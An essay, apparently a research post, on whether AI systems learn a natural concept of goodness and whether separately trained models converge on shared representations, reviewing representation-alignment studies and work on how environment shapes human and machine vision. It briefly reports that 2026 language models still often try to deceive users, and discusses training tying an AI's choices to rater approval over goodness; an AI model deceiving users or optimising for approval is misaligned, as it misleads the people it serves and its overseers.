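A successful con artist understands trust very well and uses that understanding to exploit people. A commenter under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues more generally that concepts determine how someone categorises the world, and instincts determine what motivates them. People have concepts of perfect selfishness and perfect altruism, although they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic.

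In a simplified model, an AI system picks the plan $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) = w\,g(a) + v(a),$$

where $g(a)$ is the system's estimate of how morally good the plan is, and $v(a)$ covers everything else that influences its choice. The system has a concept of goodness if it calculates $g$ and uses it for something. Its motivation to be good is the weight $w$. A language model might calculate $g$ only to predict what a kind character in a story would do next. It would then have the concept, while $w$ could be zero or even negative.

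*Alignment By Default* (2020), by Wentworth, considers how a system might acquire both without special effort. Suppose developers keep improving current methods, and pretraining produces a model that predicts human behaviour well. The model would probably need to represent human values in some way, because values explain much of what people do. Later training on examples or rewards could then connect the system's choices to this existing representation, since using it would be easier than learning a new one. Wentworth calls this plausible but unlikely, with about a 10% chance.

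The argument can fail at either stage. People, food and trees may be natural abstractions even if "human values" is not, because values differ between cultures much more than the objects people care about do. Later training might also tie the system's choices to the wrong concept. If human raters reward its answers, "what raters approve of" fits the rewards at least as well as "what is good", and fits them better whenever the raters make mistakes. A pattern inside the network could stand for either. This is a practical form of the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests finding out what such a pattern represents by looking at how other parts of the network use it.

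### Whether a shared concept of goodness would survive optimisation

Even a system with the right motivation could have a slightly wrong concept. Kulveit discusses Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model whose behaviour leads some people to believe that models can learn a general concept of goodness through training. If this concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should still match the human one in new situations. If the two have converged only under particular conditions, they could agree in almost all ordinary use but differ when a powerful system searches for the best possible outcome.

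The same concept can lead to bad choices far more often when a system searches for the option it rates highest. Suppose an AI system's ratings of plans agree with human judgment for 999 plans in 1,000, while the remaining plan is bad but gets an extremely high rating. A person who picks a plan at random will get a bad one 0.1% of the time. A system that rates 10,000 plans and carries out the highest-rated one will almost always choose a bad one, because the chance that the 10,000 include at least one such plan is above 99.99%. This is why Kulveit worries about heavier use of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and about handing important decisions over to AI systems.

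In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, the AI researcher known as davidad proposes that language models came to grasp a natural abstraction of goodness at some level of ability between GPT-4's and Claude Opus 4.5's. He thinks the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. Alfour replies that neither people nor language models have found such an abstraction. He says human morality works in familiar situations but fails outside them, and models give contradictory moral answers depending on how a question is worded.

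This exchange offers little evidence. davidad says his confidence returned largely through conversations with language models, and that question-and-answer tests can't capture the concept he has in mind. Alfour objects that such conversations tend to amplify a person's existing ideas, especially those with little connection to practical experience. davidad concedes that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users and don't reliably act on the concept he thinks they have. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam.

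*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* also expresses the view that some current systems are already aligned enough that their own reflection and improvement would more likely than not benefit humanity. The systems would need to stay motivated by their concept of goodness while they revise it, and the concept would need to stay accurate in situations that human examples don't cover.

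## How separately trained models come to share representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow larger and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, and a capable network would infer the objects from either.

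The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images, each paired with a text. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the texts to language models, then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$. Language models that performed better on language tests also matched the vision models better. The trend was very weak when they measured similarity with CKA instead.

Huh and colleagues also outlined a possible mechanism. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

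$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 2%, and both together in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.2% of scenes. The actual rate is 5 times higher, and the natural log of that ratio, called the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is about 1.6. Contrastive training rewards a network for telling real pairs from random ones. Under some versions of this training, a network with unlimited capacity would learn vectors whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. If photographs and texts record the same co-occurrences, a vision model and a language model trained this way would learn the same similarities between concepts.

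*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) identifies several gaps in this explanation. Co-occurrences may differ between datasets. Representations with a few thousand dimensions can't reproduce a table for billions of items unless the table has a simple structure, and nobody has shown that it does. It's also unclear how the result applies to ordinary language models, which don't use contrastive training. Even if the mechanism works, it doesn't separate the effect of the world from the effect of human selection, because $P(a,b)$ depends on what people photograph and write about as well as on what happens.

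### Larger collections show that the agreement is coarse

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million image-text pairs. This means that the two models shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours in the original collection, where chance would give 0.1, and 0.08 of ten in the largest.

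Scores don't always fall this way. In the same large collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable when $k$ grew to 1% of the collection. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured only coarse agreement.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the test becoming finer when $k$ stays fixed and the collection grows. In their own experiment, the median score for vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, while the score for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. Their explanation clarifies what the fall means, but it doesn't show that vision and language models agree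 at the finer level.

Short captions could explain the disagreement, since a language model can't group cars by pose if the captions never mention it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, vision-language agreement was 83–92% of the level found between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA, which compares the full ordering of distances. Most of the agreement lay in the three largest directions of variation. Models of the same kind arranged the finer details similarly, but vision and language models arranged them differently from each other.

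The tendency of stronger language models to match vision models more closely has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original experiment. Models that outperformed the strongest original model on tests of reasoning and general knowledge matched the vision model DINOv2 less closely than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued when strength was measured by older tests of text prediction and common sense.

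### The dispute over calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected each score for chance by treating the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as zero. The correlation between the language model's strength and its CKA with the vision model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

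According to the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, separately trained models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. Koepke and colleagues object that calling this convergence "local" is misleading, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items still amount to broad categories.

Shi and colleagues dispute the other half of the conclusion. They show that the correction can itself remove a trend in CKA. For $m$ items, the average CKA score after shuffling is

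$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\tilde K)\,\mathrm{PR}(\tilde L)}}{m-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(\tilde K) = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde K)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of dimensions a representation actually uses. In the furniture example, systems A and B are one-dimensional, so their PR is 1, and with five items the chance level is 0.25. Larger models often have some layers that use many dimensions, so their chance level is higher.

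The problem arises because Gröger and colleagues compare all pairs of layers and keep the highest score. The highest real score might come from one pair of layers and the highest chance score from another. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a chance threshold of 0.20, while a large model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are $(0.50-0.20)/0.80 = 0.38$ for the small model and $(0.60-0.45)/0.55 = 0.27$ for the large one, so the small model ranks higher after correction despite its lower raw score.

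The correction had a similar effect on some real models. In the first LLaMA family, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The correlation almost disappeared in the BLOOMZ family, falling from 0.89 to −0.02, but survived in the Pythia family, where it fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. However, the LLaMA result rests on three model sizes, and a different way of preparing the data reversed the fixed-layer trend for BLOOMZ. These results leave convergence in overall geometry unproven, but they don't refute it.

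You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two questions that this dispute mixes together: whether a comparison is local or global, and whether it concerns relations or distances. Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two models agree if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. This agreement also rises with model strength after correction for chance. They then give each shared link a weight,

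$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A(i,j) - \log d_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are rescaled distances in the two models and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ but almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. As the test becomes stricter, agreement falls and the trend flattens.

The evidence from spanning trees is mostly local, because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models had in common, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour score at $k=1$. After all these tests, there is still good evidence that models agree about broad groups of items, but much less that they agree about exact distances.

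### Untrained models can look alike too

Some of the similarity between models does not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA score was 0.864 for pairs of untrained models and 0.612 for pairs of trained ones. The neighbour score was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because they share the transformer design, which nearly all current language models use, and that training makes them less alike.

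This is a useful warning, but the size of the difference is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same work, trained models score between 0.83 and 0.90 on problems of different difficulty, and the gap between these figures and 0.612 isn't explained in the main text. The lower figure might include more of the late layers, where agreement was 0.274, compared with 0.875 in earlier ones. CKA can also be high by chance here, because the models have more dimensions than there are problems, but that can't explain the neighbour score. A likelier reason is that even random layers combine the words of a problem in a regular way, so problems with similar wording produce similar activity.

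Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A simple classifier trained to detect correct answers from one model's activity was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed 1.5% of its answers in one test and 5.5% in another. Two models may therefore contain similar information without using it, and a pattern counts as a concept only if something the system does depends on it.

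### How a shared hidden structure produces shared middle layers

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, studied why models that have no data in common would still represent things alike. They used artificial languages, where researchers know exactly what the data have in common.

Suppose a hidden symbol P stands for some piece of content. Language A expresses P as "ka lo" or "mi tu", and language B expresses it as "zed fi" or "or wen". Both languages have the same rules about which hidden symbols can follow P. A model trained only on language A can predict better if it treats "ka lo" and "mi tu" alike, because similar text tends to follow both. A model trained only on language B can likewise predict better if it groups "zed fi" with "or wen". The two models' training data have no words in common, but both models have to infer when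 P has occurred.

The actual experiment used a hierarchy of such symbols. Each sentence starts from one symbol at the top. Each symbol expands into one of four possible pairs of symbols at the level below, so four steps produce 16 words. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so each pair can be traced back to the symbol that produced it. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different symbols and rules below. To make a sentence and its translation, the researchers generated the upper levels once and then completed the lower levels separately in each language.

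For this kind of language, a procedure called belief propagation makes the best possible prediction of the next word. It first works upward from the words seen so far to the hidden symbols, then downward to the next word. Let $\mathbf{u}^{(\ell)}$ be the list of probabilities for the symbol at level $\ell$. If each layer of a network carries out one step and keeps the earlier results, then after $k$ upward steps it contains

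$$\mathbf{h}^{(k)} = \mathbf{u}^{(1)} \oplus \mathbf{u}^{(2)} \oplus \cdots \oplus \mathbf{u}^{(k)},$$

where $\oplus$ means placing the lists side by side. With four levels there are seven steps. The following table shows them for two languages that differ in their words and in the level just above the words.

| Step | What the network works out | Same symbols in both languages? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current symbol one level above the words | No |
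| 2 | Current symbol two levels up | Yes |
| 3 | Current symbol three levels up | Yes |
| 4 | Next symbol three levels up | Yes |
| 5 | Next symbol two levels up | Yes |
| 6 | Next symbol one level up | No |
| 7 | Next word | No |

The theory therefore predicts that translations look most alike in the middle layers, though not identical, because the network still needs the language-specific information to choose the next word. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these languages and found this pattern. It also appeared when they trained one model only on language A and another only on language B. Similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels.

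Similarity also depended on the amount of data, appearing only as training data increased and predictions improved. Models learn the lower rules first, so a model with few examples may never reach the levels that the languages share. This could explain why better language models might match other models more closely, even if they haven't seen the same sentences.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity from alignment. Representations of two languages are similar if they arrange items in the same way, even if they use different directions of the space. They are aligned if the directions match too, so that a classifier trained on one language works on the other without changes. A single model trained on both languages developed similar representations of them from shared structure alone, but alignment required sentences that mixed the languages. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pieces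 in each sentence came from the other language, the number of training sentences needed was proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Without mixing, more data did not produce substantial alignment.

To test the theory on human languages, they derived a new prediction from it. A middle layer should contain both new, abstract information and older information about the words. Subtracting the part that can be predicted linearly from the previous layer should leave a higher proportion of abstract information, making the representations of translations more similar. Similarity did increase in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, tested on European Parliament proceedings in English, Romanian and Polish.

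These experiments provide a concrete example of Wentworth's idea. The hidden symbols at the level where the languages separate are an exact natural latent for each translation pair. Someone who knows these symbols can learn nothing more about one sentence from the other, and the symbols can be worked out from either sentence alone. Two networks learned this structure separately, as natural abstraction would predict.

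But the researchers built in the shared structure themselves. In human languages, the upper levels might reflect the structure of the world or human ways of dividing it up that speakers of both languages share. English and Polish records of a parliamentary debate both refer to votes, budgets and amendments, which exist only because people created them. The theory applies equally to natural things like trees and human creations like budgets, so it explains convergence but not where the shared concepts come from.

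### The object-attribute account

Bangachev and colleagues propose that what models share is a table of objects and their attributes. A dog is an animal, furry and often a pet, while a lorry is a vehicle with wheels. They write the representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta.$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes $X$ has, and it is the same for every model. $M(X)$ lists the weight a particular model gives each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions the model uses for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise.

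If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two objects is roughly the sum of $M_i(X_1)M_i(X_2)$ over the attributes they share. Objects with many attributes in common are then close together in every model, but the distances depend on how much weight each model gives each attribute. For example, a model that gives more weight to "furry" and one that gives more weight to "pet" might both place dogs near cats, but at different distances. This fits the finding that models agree on neighbours more than on distances.

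To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to 30 representations from language, image and mixed models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. The neighbour score was usually higher for these sparse features than for the original representations, especially between models of pictures and models of text. This supports the account, but sparse autoencoders have known faults, and the features they find may not be the attributes a person would name. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

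Language models agreed with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, more closely on common English words than on rare ones. The agreement score fell roughly linearly as $1/\sqrt{q}$ increased, where $q$ is a word's frequency. Statistical errors shrink in the same way as a sample grows, so rare words probably have noisier representations. The trend held when the researchers compared only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. Word frequency depends on what people write about, so people's choices influence which concepts models agree on, even if the attributes themselves come from the world.

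### Carrying a word from one model to another

Most of these experiments compare models' activity without testing its effects. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether a direction that makes one model more likely to produce a word does the same in another model.

In a language model, each word $t$ has a vector $u_t$ in the output layer, and the word's score depends on how well the final activity matches it. Murphy and Brostow wanted the corresponding direction at an earlier layer $\ell$. They calculated how a small change there affects the final layer, at the same position in the text or later, and averaged the result over many texts:

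$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t, \qquad J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{texts},\, i} \; \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial b_j}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ in the text, and $b_j$ is the activity at the final layer and position $j$. The vector $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word $t$. Adding $v_{\text{dog}}$ to the activity should make "dog" more likely, and should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor".

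Murphy and Brostow first compared the arrangement of these vectors in 23 language models from five families. The average CKA score between families, corrected so that unrelated models score zero, was 0.78 in late layers. Output vectors alone gave 0.64, and replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the trained output vectors gave 0.57. Training increased agreement here, unlike in Usama and Chang's experiment, but the two experiments measure different things: directions that affect single words, and activity in response to whole problems. The late-layer score was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed what simple word co-occurrence statistics could explain.

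For each pair of language models, the researchers then used the Procrustes method to fit a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They added a rotated vector to the second model and recorded how the scores of 2,499 other words changed. In middle layers, these changes had a correlation of 0.78 with the changes produced by the second model's own vector for the same word. The best linear map, which can stretch the space as well as turn it, reached 0.85. The rotation's correlation was therefore 92% of the best linear map's, and the share was the same in late layers. This figure compares correlations, so it doesn't mean that the rotated vector was 92% as effective as the model's own.

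Rotations preserve angles, so the more closely a rotation fits one model's word vectors to another's, the more similar the relations between words are in the two models. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred vectors for the same words in the two models. A rotation with uniform scaling carries one set exactly onto the other if and only if $YY^\top = c^2 XX^\top$ for some constant $c$, which means that the words have the same arrangement apart from overall size.

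Murphy and Brostow then tried the same method on models that work with images. In one test, they showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL two dog photographs side by side and added a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector to the half of its image data that covered one dog. Across tests of this kind, the model named the new object only in that half 92% of the time. The table compares the rotated vectors with the receiving models' own vectors.

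| Receiving model | What it learned from | Effect of the rotated vector | Effect of its own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Images with text | New object named in 92% of tests | 100% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Images with text | New object drawn in 55% of images | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Photographs with category labels | Log-odds up by 3.1 | Up by 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from the classifiers | Mostly text | Log-odds up by 3.1 | Up by 15.7 |

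The first two models learned from images and text together, so they could have learned the shared arrangement from that pairing. Murphy and Brostow ran a stronger test with 19 vision transformers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and had never received text. They fitted each rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed some transfer in both directions.

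An increase of 3.1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of the target category by about 20. This log-odds increase was only 23% of what the classifier's own vector achieved, and two thirds of it also went to closely related categories, such as other kinds of dog. The target beat all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The transfer mostly reached the right group of categories but often missed the exact one.

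### The readout condition

The method failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. These networks have no output for "dog", so Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier after training. The resulting vectors matched those of language models less well than vectors from networks with random layers did (neighbour scores of 0.140 and 0.174), and larger networks matched worse. CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match images with captions, also lost their agreement once the researchers removed what their text halves could explain.

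The activity of these same networks does resemble that of language models. Murphy and Brostow conclude that for this activity to affect the output in the same way as in a language model, a network seems to need training with a semantic readout, which is an output layer of words or named categories. This suggests that learning from photographs may be enough to group similar things together, while words or labels lead a network to use those groups as a language model does.

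The evidence for this condition is weaker than the evidence for transfer between language models. The networks with and without a readout also differ in their training data and training task, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the readout. The method also starts from output vectors for words, which puts a network without such outputs at a disadvantage. A better test would train two copies of the same network on the same photographs, one with category labels and one without.

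Image classifiers learned from human concepts even though they weren't trained on text. People chose the 1,000 ImageNet categories from a dictionary-like database of English, then sorted the photographs into them. A network trained this way learns which pictures people call a beagle and which they call a terrier. Its agreement with a language model could therefore come from the labels, the photographs or the animals themselves.

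### What agreement between models implies about human concepts

These experiments all compare models with other models, so they do not measure how human-like the representations are. Two networks could both group pictures by a texture that people never notice and still score as highly similar.

The experiments don't measure the effect of human-built environments either. The Wikipedia images, captions, parliamentary records and ImageNet labels all come from people, so there is no data from a non-human source for comparison. Koepke and colleagues expect coarse agreement from overlapping internet training data alone. Models of proteins and materials learn from less human description, but they also learn about different objects.

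The disagreement over fine detail counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which all capable models reach one representation. It counts less against Wentworth's version, because a natural latent contains only what each part of a system reveals on its own. If the parts are a photograph and a short caption, the shared information might be "a red car on a road", while the car's exact pose appears only in the photograph. We would then expect models to agree about categories and disagree about details. Stakenborg's account predicts the same pattern, since people took the photograph and wrote the caption.

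Even if models are converging on a representation of human-made data, the evidence doesn't support the inference that this data also limits how capable they can become. A representation determines which inputs a system treats as similar, but not how well it reasons about them. In Usama and Chang's tests, pairs of models were slightly more alike on problems where they gave different answers (CKA score 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906). Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models kept improving on reasoning tests after their agreement with vision models had levelled off.

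## How built surroundings and the choice of photographs shape vision

People build rooms with straight walls and square corners, hold their cameras level, and usually put whatever interests them in the middle of the picture. A network trained on their photographs can learn these patterns as well as the shapes of chairs and dogs. Psychologists were studying whether built surroundings shape human vision long before anyone trained networks on photographs, and their debate shows how hard the effect is to isolate.

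### The carpentered-world hypothesis

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length with fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits showed versions of the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and recorded how rectangular the buildings in each place were. The illusion was strong among American students and almost absent in some African groups. The researchers proposed the carpentered-world hypothesis, which holds that people learn the illusion from living among rectangular buildings.

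The far corner of a room looks like a vertical line with fins spreading outwards, while the near corner of a building looks like one with its fins folded back. The psychologist Richard Gregory suggested that someone used to such corners unconsciously treats the line with outward fins as further away. A more distant object has to be larger to produce an image of the same size, so that line would look longer.

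In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) conclude that this account is almost certainly false. They point out that animals see the illusion too. Guppies from a tank of gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and when the lines were equal, they chose the one that looks longer to people. The illusion also works with curves or dots instead of straight lines, and by touch. In one experiment with raised ridges, one ridge had to be 30% longer than the other to feel the same length, compared with 28% for the visual version.

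Nine children in India who had been blind from cataracts since infancy saw the illusion shortly after surgeons replaced the lens in one eye and the eyepatch came off. All nine gave the expected answer on every version of the figure, which shows that the illusion doesn't require years of seeing corners. But the children only had to say which line was longer, so experience may still influence how strong the illusion is.

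A study by Howe and Purves bears on the weaker claim, that buildings strengthen the illusion. They used a laser scanner to measure the distance of every point in pictures of grass, trees and hills, then looked for places that matched the lines and fins of the figure. Where the fins spread outwards, the physical object corresponding to the line tended to be longer. Adding scenes with buildings did not change the strength of this tendency. A learner could therefore acquire the same bias from scenes with or without buildings.

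Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in the original data. Segall and colleagues excluded more than half of the participants in some groups, in some cases because they chose the illusory answer every time. Segall's team acknowledged that including everyone would have brought their Zulu sample closer to the Western ones. Workers at a gold mine near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible, although they worked in a man-made environment. In earlier research by W.H.R. Rivers, the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, showed the strongest illusion.

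### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

Populations do differ in how they see some other illusions. The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first.

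These figures combine people who saw one shape with people who saw both. Counted separately, 81% of the American and British viewers saw only rectangles, while 48% of the villagers saw only circles (blue News, 2025). About half of the villagers therefore also saw the rectangles, but not first. The difference seems to be mainly in which grouping people see most easily, although most of the urban viewers never reported the circles.

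Himba villages have mostly round huts, but villagers also differ from city dwellers in schooling, work and experience with printed pictures, so architecture may not explain the result. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that more research would be needed to link the result to the shapes of buildings. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* covers more illusions and finds that rural Namibians often miss patterns that are obvious to British and American viewers, and vice versa.

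Comparing members of one people removes some of these differences. Linnell and colleagues studied how light a patch looks against different backgrounds. Himba who had moved to town responded more like Westerners than like traditional Himba, so ancestry can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attributed the difference to whether people attend to details or to the whole scene. Right angles have little to do with how light a patch looks, so something else about town life probably matters.

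There is strong evidence against the carpentered-world account of the Müller-Lyer illusion. There is also fairly good evidence that experience affects how people group ambiguous shapes, but nobody has shown that buildings are the cause. Researchers can train two identical networks on images of different surroundings, a controlled comparison they can't make with people.

### Training networks on rotated photographs

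People and many animals detect small changes in angle more easily near vertical and horizontal than near the diagonals, a bias known as the oblique effect. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, a visual system with limited resources devotes more of them to the most common edge orientations, which in natural images are vertical and horizontal. Anatomy is another possible cause, because the systems that control balance and eye movements are organised around the horizontal axis.

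Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, used the popular image-recognition network VGG-16 to test the role of experience. They made three versions of the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs: upright, rotated by 22.5° and rotated by 45°. They covered the borders of every picture with a soft-edged round mask, because a square frame would have added vertical and horizontal edges. They trained four networks on each version, all with the same design and task.

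A network has no balance organs, but it receives pictures as a square grid of pixels, which could favour vertical and horizontal. Researchers can test whether the grid or the photographs cause the bias by rotating the training photographs. The bias should turn with the photographs if they cause it, and stay where it is if the grid does.

To measure the bias, Henderson and Serences showed the networks patterns at 180 orientations, one degree apart, and calculated the Fisher information at each angle $\theta$:

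$$F(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)}.$$

Here $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit $i$, $f_i'(\theta)$ is how quickly that response changes with the angle, and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of the response across patterns with the same angle. A unit helps to tell 10° from 11° if its response changes a lot between the two angles and varies little among patterns with the same angle. For example, a unit whose response changes by 2 per degree contributes 1 to the sum if its variance is 4, and 0.25 if its variance is 16.

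The bias score compares the information near the orientations of interest with the information at a baseline orientation:

$$B = \frac{F_{\text{peak}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{peak}} + F_{\text{base}}}.$$

A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 0.5 means that there is three times as much information at the peak.

The bias depended on how the training photographs were rotated. Networks trained on upright photographs were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, while those trained on photographs rotated by 22.5° or 45° were most sensitive near orientations shifted by the same angle. More units responded to the orientations that were common in the training photographs, and those units were more selective. Untrained networks had almost no bias. In the deepest layer, a standard VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs had a bias more than five times as large as an untrained one. In a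 network trained on upright photographs, the bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy had levelled off, so it may help with recognising objects.

Only the orientation of the pictures changed, so this experiment cleanly measures an effect of the environment. The networks' bias resembled the human one but did not match it exactly. They were most sensitive about 5° to either side of the most common orientations and less sensitive at the exact angle, whereas people's sensitivity usually has a single peak there. Henderson and Serences suggest that the networks were detecting common orientations rather than measuring them precisely.

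The experiment doesn't show where the vertical and horizontal edges came from. Buildings and furniture supply many of them, but so do tree trunks and the horizon. Photographers also contribute by holding the camera level. An animal that often tilts its head would see a different mix of edge orientations on the same street.

*Orientation bias and abstraction in working memory* (2025) reports orientation biases in several kinds of newer network, including transformers, tested with 144 objects at 16 orientations. The researchers used existing models and did not retrain them on rotated pictures, so the study extends the earlier finding to these networks but does not repeat the causal test.

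*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) examines how commercial models that accept pictures and text read eye-test charts showing the letter E facing in different directions. The models were accurate when the E faced right, and most of their errors fell on a single direction. The paper attributes this to training images in which things appear upright, so that an uncertain model defaults to the most common orientation. This explanation is plausible but untested. An E also faces right in almost all printed text, so the models could have learned this default from writing instead of photographs.

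### How framing tells a network what counts as a thing

Photographers also decide where an object appears in the picture. This matters for a common kind of self-supervised training in which a network receives two random crops of one picture and learns to represent them similarly.

Suppose a chair fills the middle 60% of a photograph's width, and each crop covers half the width. Every crop then includes part of the chair, so the network learns to represent different parts of the chair alike. Now suppose the chair fills only a tenth of the width of a wide view of the room, starting a tenth of the way from the left edge. A random crop then includes some of the chair 40% of the time, and two independent crops both do so only 16% of the time. The network will more often learn to match a chair with a window, which is more useful for recognising rooms than chairs. Centring an object therefore works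 a little like labelling it, because it indicates which parts of the scene belong together.

More varied pictures might still make a network more like people. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* suggests that adding faces and scenes could enrich what a network learns.

Video from cameras on children's heads can reduce deliberate framing. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on such video from one child and the words the child heard. Nobody composes these pictures, although a child turns towards interesting things and brings toys close to its face. The video removes much of the photographer's influence, but most of the builder's remains because the surroundings are still a furnished home. To measure the effect of framing, researchers would need to train the same network separately on the video frames and on an equal number of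 composed photographs of the same homes, without speech in either case.

Photographs also record which things appear together. Bracci (2023) found that networks trained to recognise objects had learned which animals belong in which scenes, and that their late layers closely matched human judgments of these pairings. The animals' habitats explain part of the match. People also choose which animals to photograph and where, and a network trained on a collection full of zoo pictures would learn different associations.

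### Changing what the pictures show

Raugel and colleagues varied the content of the pictures much more, training networks on ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training on any of the three made a network's activity more similar to that of the human brain by three measures: how well it predicted brain activity, whether the order of its layers matched the order of brain regions, and whether it matched the order of brain responses over time. Ordinary photographs led to the highest scores on all three measures. This advantage appeared both in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process images, and in a region of the prefrontal cortex.

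The environment effect is therefore positive here, but networks can also become partly brain-like by training on pictures without everyday objects. Raugel and colleagues suggest that all three kinds of image share simple statistics, such as patterns of edges, that are enough for early visual features to start forming. We can't use the advantage of ordinary photographs to choose between Stakenborg's account and Wentworth's, because these photographs differ from the other images in both their objects and their framing.

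Less extreme changes alter particular abilities. In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024), Rajesh, Jacob and Arun compared nine networks trained on pictures of objects, scenes or faces. They looked for effects known from human and animal vision, including the Thatcher effect, in which people easily notice flipped eyes and a flipped mouth in an upright face but hardly notice them when the whole face is upside down.

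| Property | Trained on objects | Trained on scenes | Trained on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing mirror images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thatcher effect | No | No | Yes |
| Handling partly hidden objects | Yes | Lost in convolutional networks | Lost in convolutional networks |
| Sensitivity to three-dimensional shape | No | Yes | Yes |

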